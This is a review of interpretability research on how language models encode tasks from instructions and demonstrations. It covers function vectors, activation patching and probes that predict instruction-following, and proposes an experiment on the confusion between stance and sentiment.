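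1. Run the model on prompts that it gets right, and record the average output $\bar{a}$ of every attention head.
2. Run it on uninformative prompts, such as demonstrations with shuffled labels. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
3. Keep the 20 heads with the largest effects.
4. Add up their average outputs. The sum is the function vector.

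In symbols, the effect of a head $a$ on an uninformative prompt $\tilde{p}$ with right answer $y$ is

$$\text{effect}(a) = p(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a := \bar{a}) - p(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

For instructions, the uninformative prompts were random-looking strings of tokens, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. Davidson and colleagues used about 50 simple datasets and models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the best models, adding a function vector taken from instructions raised accuracy on bare questions from under 20% to over 50%.

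Instructions and demonstrations mostly relied on different heads. They shared 7 of their top 20 heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 73% overlap in lexical task heads, because the studies select heads by different criteria. A head can name a task without being among the 20 with the largest effect on the answer. Yang and colleagues report that their heads differ from the ones behind function vectors, so models probably have at least two partly separate ways of representing a task.

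Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors by choosing the heads with one kind of prompt and recording their outputs with the other. Both mixtures did worse than an ordinary function vector, but the loss was mostly smaller when they chose the heads with instructions and recorded the outputs with demonstrations than the other way round. Demonstrations thus seem to put more useful information into the heads that instructions rely on than instructions put into the heads that demonstrations rely on.

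This asymmetry may help explain why a worked example can repair a prompt when a clearer description can't. A demonstration could strengthen the signal in heads the instruction already uses and activate heads the instruction barely reaches. Another sentence of instruction would mostly go through the same heads as the first. In line with this, adding both function vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone.

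But this evidence has limits. In some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention, not new information. Davidson and colleagues also built the vectors from prompts that had succeeded, so they did not test whether demonstrations help when the model has misread an instruction. They left out several classification datasets because a short instruction didn't convey the answer format, which a demonstration does. Stance labelling is a classification task, and much of a demonstration's benefit there may come from showing the model when to use "none".

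The two abilities also develop at different stages of training. Function vectors from demonstrations worked in models trained only on raw text, while those from instructions worked much better after further training. In the OLMo 2 models, the instruction vectors improved with training on example answers and again with training on preferences between answers, but barely improved during the final reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues suggest that learning from demonstrations is the more basic ability.

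### What the model has settled before it reads the post

These models process text from left to right, so if the instruction comes before the post, the numbers that represent the instruction can't depend on the post. A model could therefore favour the sentiment reading before it reaches any angry words in the post.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, examined the model's state at the last token of an instruction. They used pairs of tasks with the same input, such as asking for an animal's typical colour or whether it can fly. They ran the model with a filler token in place of the instruction, then copied in the state from a run with the real instruction. This moved the right answer up the ranking of possible next tokens, so the model had formed a usable summary of the task by the end of the instruction.

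For the question about flying, the summary seems to have formed even earlier. The instruction had a second sentence asking for "yes" or "no", but when the researchers traced strong paths from each token to the answer, the full stop ending the first sentence had the most.

A simple classifier could identify the task an instruction described from these states with over 98% accuracy, even when the researchers reworded the instruction. This also worked in the base models, which had no instruction tuning, so a model can contain information about the task but make little use of it. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning teaches the model to use the summary to select which heads do the later processing. In their smaller models, different instructions activated nearly the same heads in the early layers and different ones in the later layers.

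Copying the state from two layers at once often had a larger effect than the two separate effects added together. An experiment that changes one component at a time can therefore underestimate how much that component matters, which may be one reason some effects of single heads look small.

These results suggest how to narrow down where a misreading arises. If the model's state at the end of the instruction resembles its state for a sentiment prompt, the wording is the likely cause, and the model should mislabel most disagreement items. If the state resembles that for a stance prompt but the model still mislabels the angriest supporters, the error arises later, when the model processes the post.

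### Predicting whether a model will follow an instruction

In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) tested whether a failure can be detected from the same internal state, before the model writes anything. They used five types of instruction that a program can check, such as including or avoiding certain keywords, and combined each type with the same 100 writing tasks. They then trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, to predict from the model's state whether it would comply.

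The researchers scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for the state just before the reply. The last column gives the share of instructions followed before and after they moved the state in the direction the probe associated with success.

| Model | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new types of instruction | Instructions followed (%) |
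|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.52 | 57 → 59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 61 → 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 58 → 64 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 71 → 74 |

The probes worked on new writing tasks but performed close to chance on new types of instruction. Training them on 25 instruction types instead of four didn't help.

Heo and colleagues take the scores for new tasks as a sign that models may "know" in advance whether they will comply. Much of the result could have a simpler explanation. If the researchers pooled the five instruction types, as their description suggests, a probe could score well just by identifying the type. For example, if a model always follows one type and follows another half the time, a probe that identifies only the type would reach an AUROC of 0.83 on an equal mixture of the two. Phi-3 mini, which had the highest AUROC, did follow one of the five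 types every time. This explanation would also account for the failure on new types. Reporting the AUROC within each type would show whether it is right.

Moving the state had small effects, but it worked better than moving it in random directions, which lowered compliance in all four models. The researchers trained the final probes on the same prompts they used for this test, and they report slightly worse results with separate prompts.

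Heo and colleagues also checked what the direction represents by changing 20 prompts in three ways. Rewording a prompt moved the model's state along this direction more than making the instruction easier or changing how familiar the task was. The comparison with familiarity is hard to interpret, because they write that high perplexity indicates a familiar task. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, so familiar tasks should have low perplexity.

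Newer models still fail on some variants of a prompt. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote ten versions of each of 541 prompts by rewording them, adding a harmless extra request or changing a detail such as a word limit. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions in about 78% of cases, a relative drop of 18.3%.

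That drop alone isn't evidence that wording matters, because a model that failed at random 4.1% of the time, whatever the wording, would pass all ten versions in only $0.959^{10} \approx 66\%$ of cases. Dong and colleagues also tried three ways to improve reliability. One was predicting failures, but generating several replies and rejecting the bad ones worked best.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would not detect a misreading of "support", because a model that reports tone still passes every format check. The probe would have to be trained on items where the two readings give different labels, with success defined as matching the intended label.

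### A missing experiment on stance and sentiment

None of these studies traces the confusion between stance and sentiment inside a model. Most of their evidence also comes from models with 1 to 13 billion parameters doing simple tasks, so it may not apply to the large reasoning models that people now use. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and could correct a misreading or abandon a correct reading during those steps.

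One result suggests that such models are harder to read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict, before a model began its reply, whether it would answer correctly. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.64 at the high reasoning setting, while a nonlinear one reached 0.76, so the linear probe missed part of the signal. The probes were tested on predicting correct answers, not on detecting whether the model had identified the right task.

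A researcher could test this directly in a small open model with existing methods. They would write many versions of an instruction that clearly asks for the author's stance and many versions of one that clearly asks for tone, with the same label words in both. A probe trained to distinguish the two from the model's internal states could then show which one the ambiguous question about "support" resembles more.

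The probe alone wouldn't show that the model uses this information. To test that, the researcher would copy the state at several layers at once from runs with the clear stance instruction into runs with the ambiguous one, then check the labels for angry supporters and cheerful opponents. If those labels became correct while the labels for agreement items stayed the same, the model would already have had the skill, and its reading of the instruction would have caused the errors. In a reasoning model, the researcher would have to repeat the measurement at several points in the written reasoning, because the model's reading at the end of the instruction may not be the one that produces the answer.
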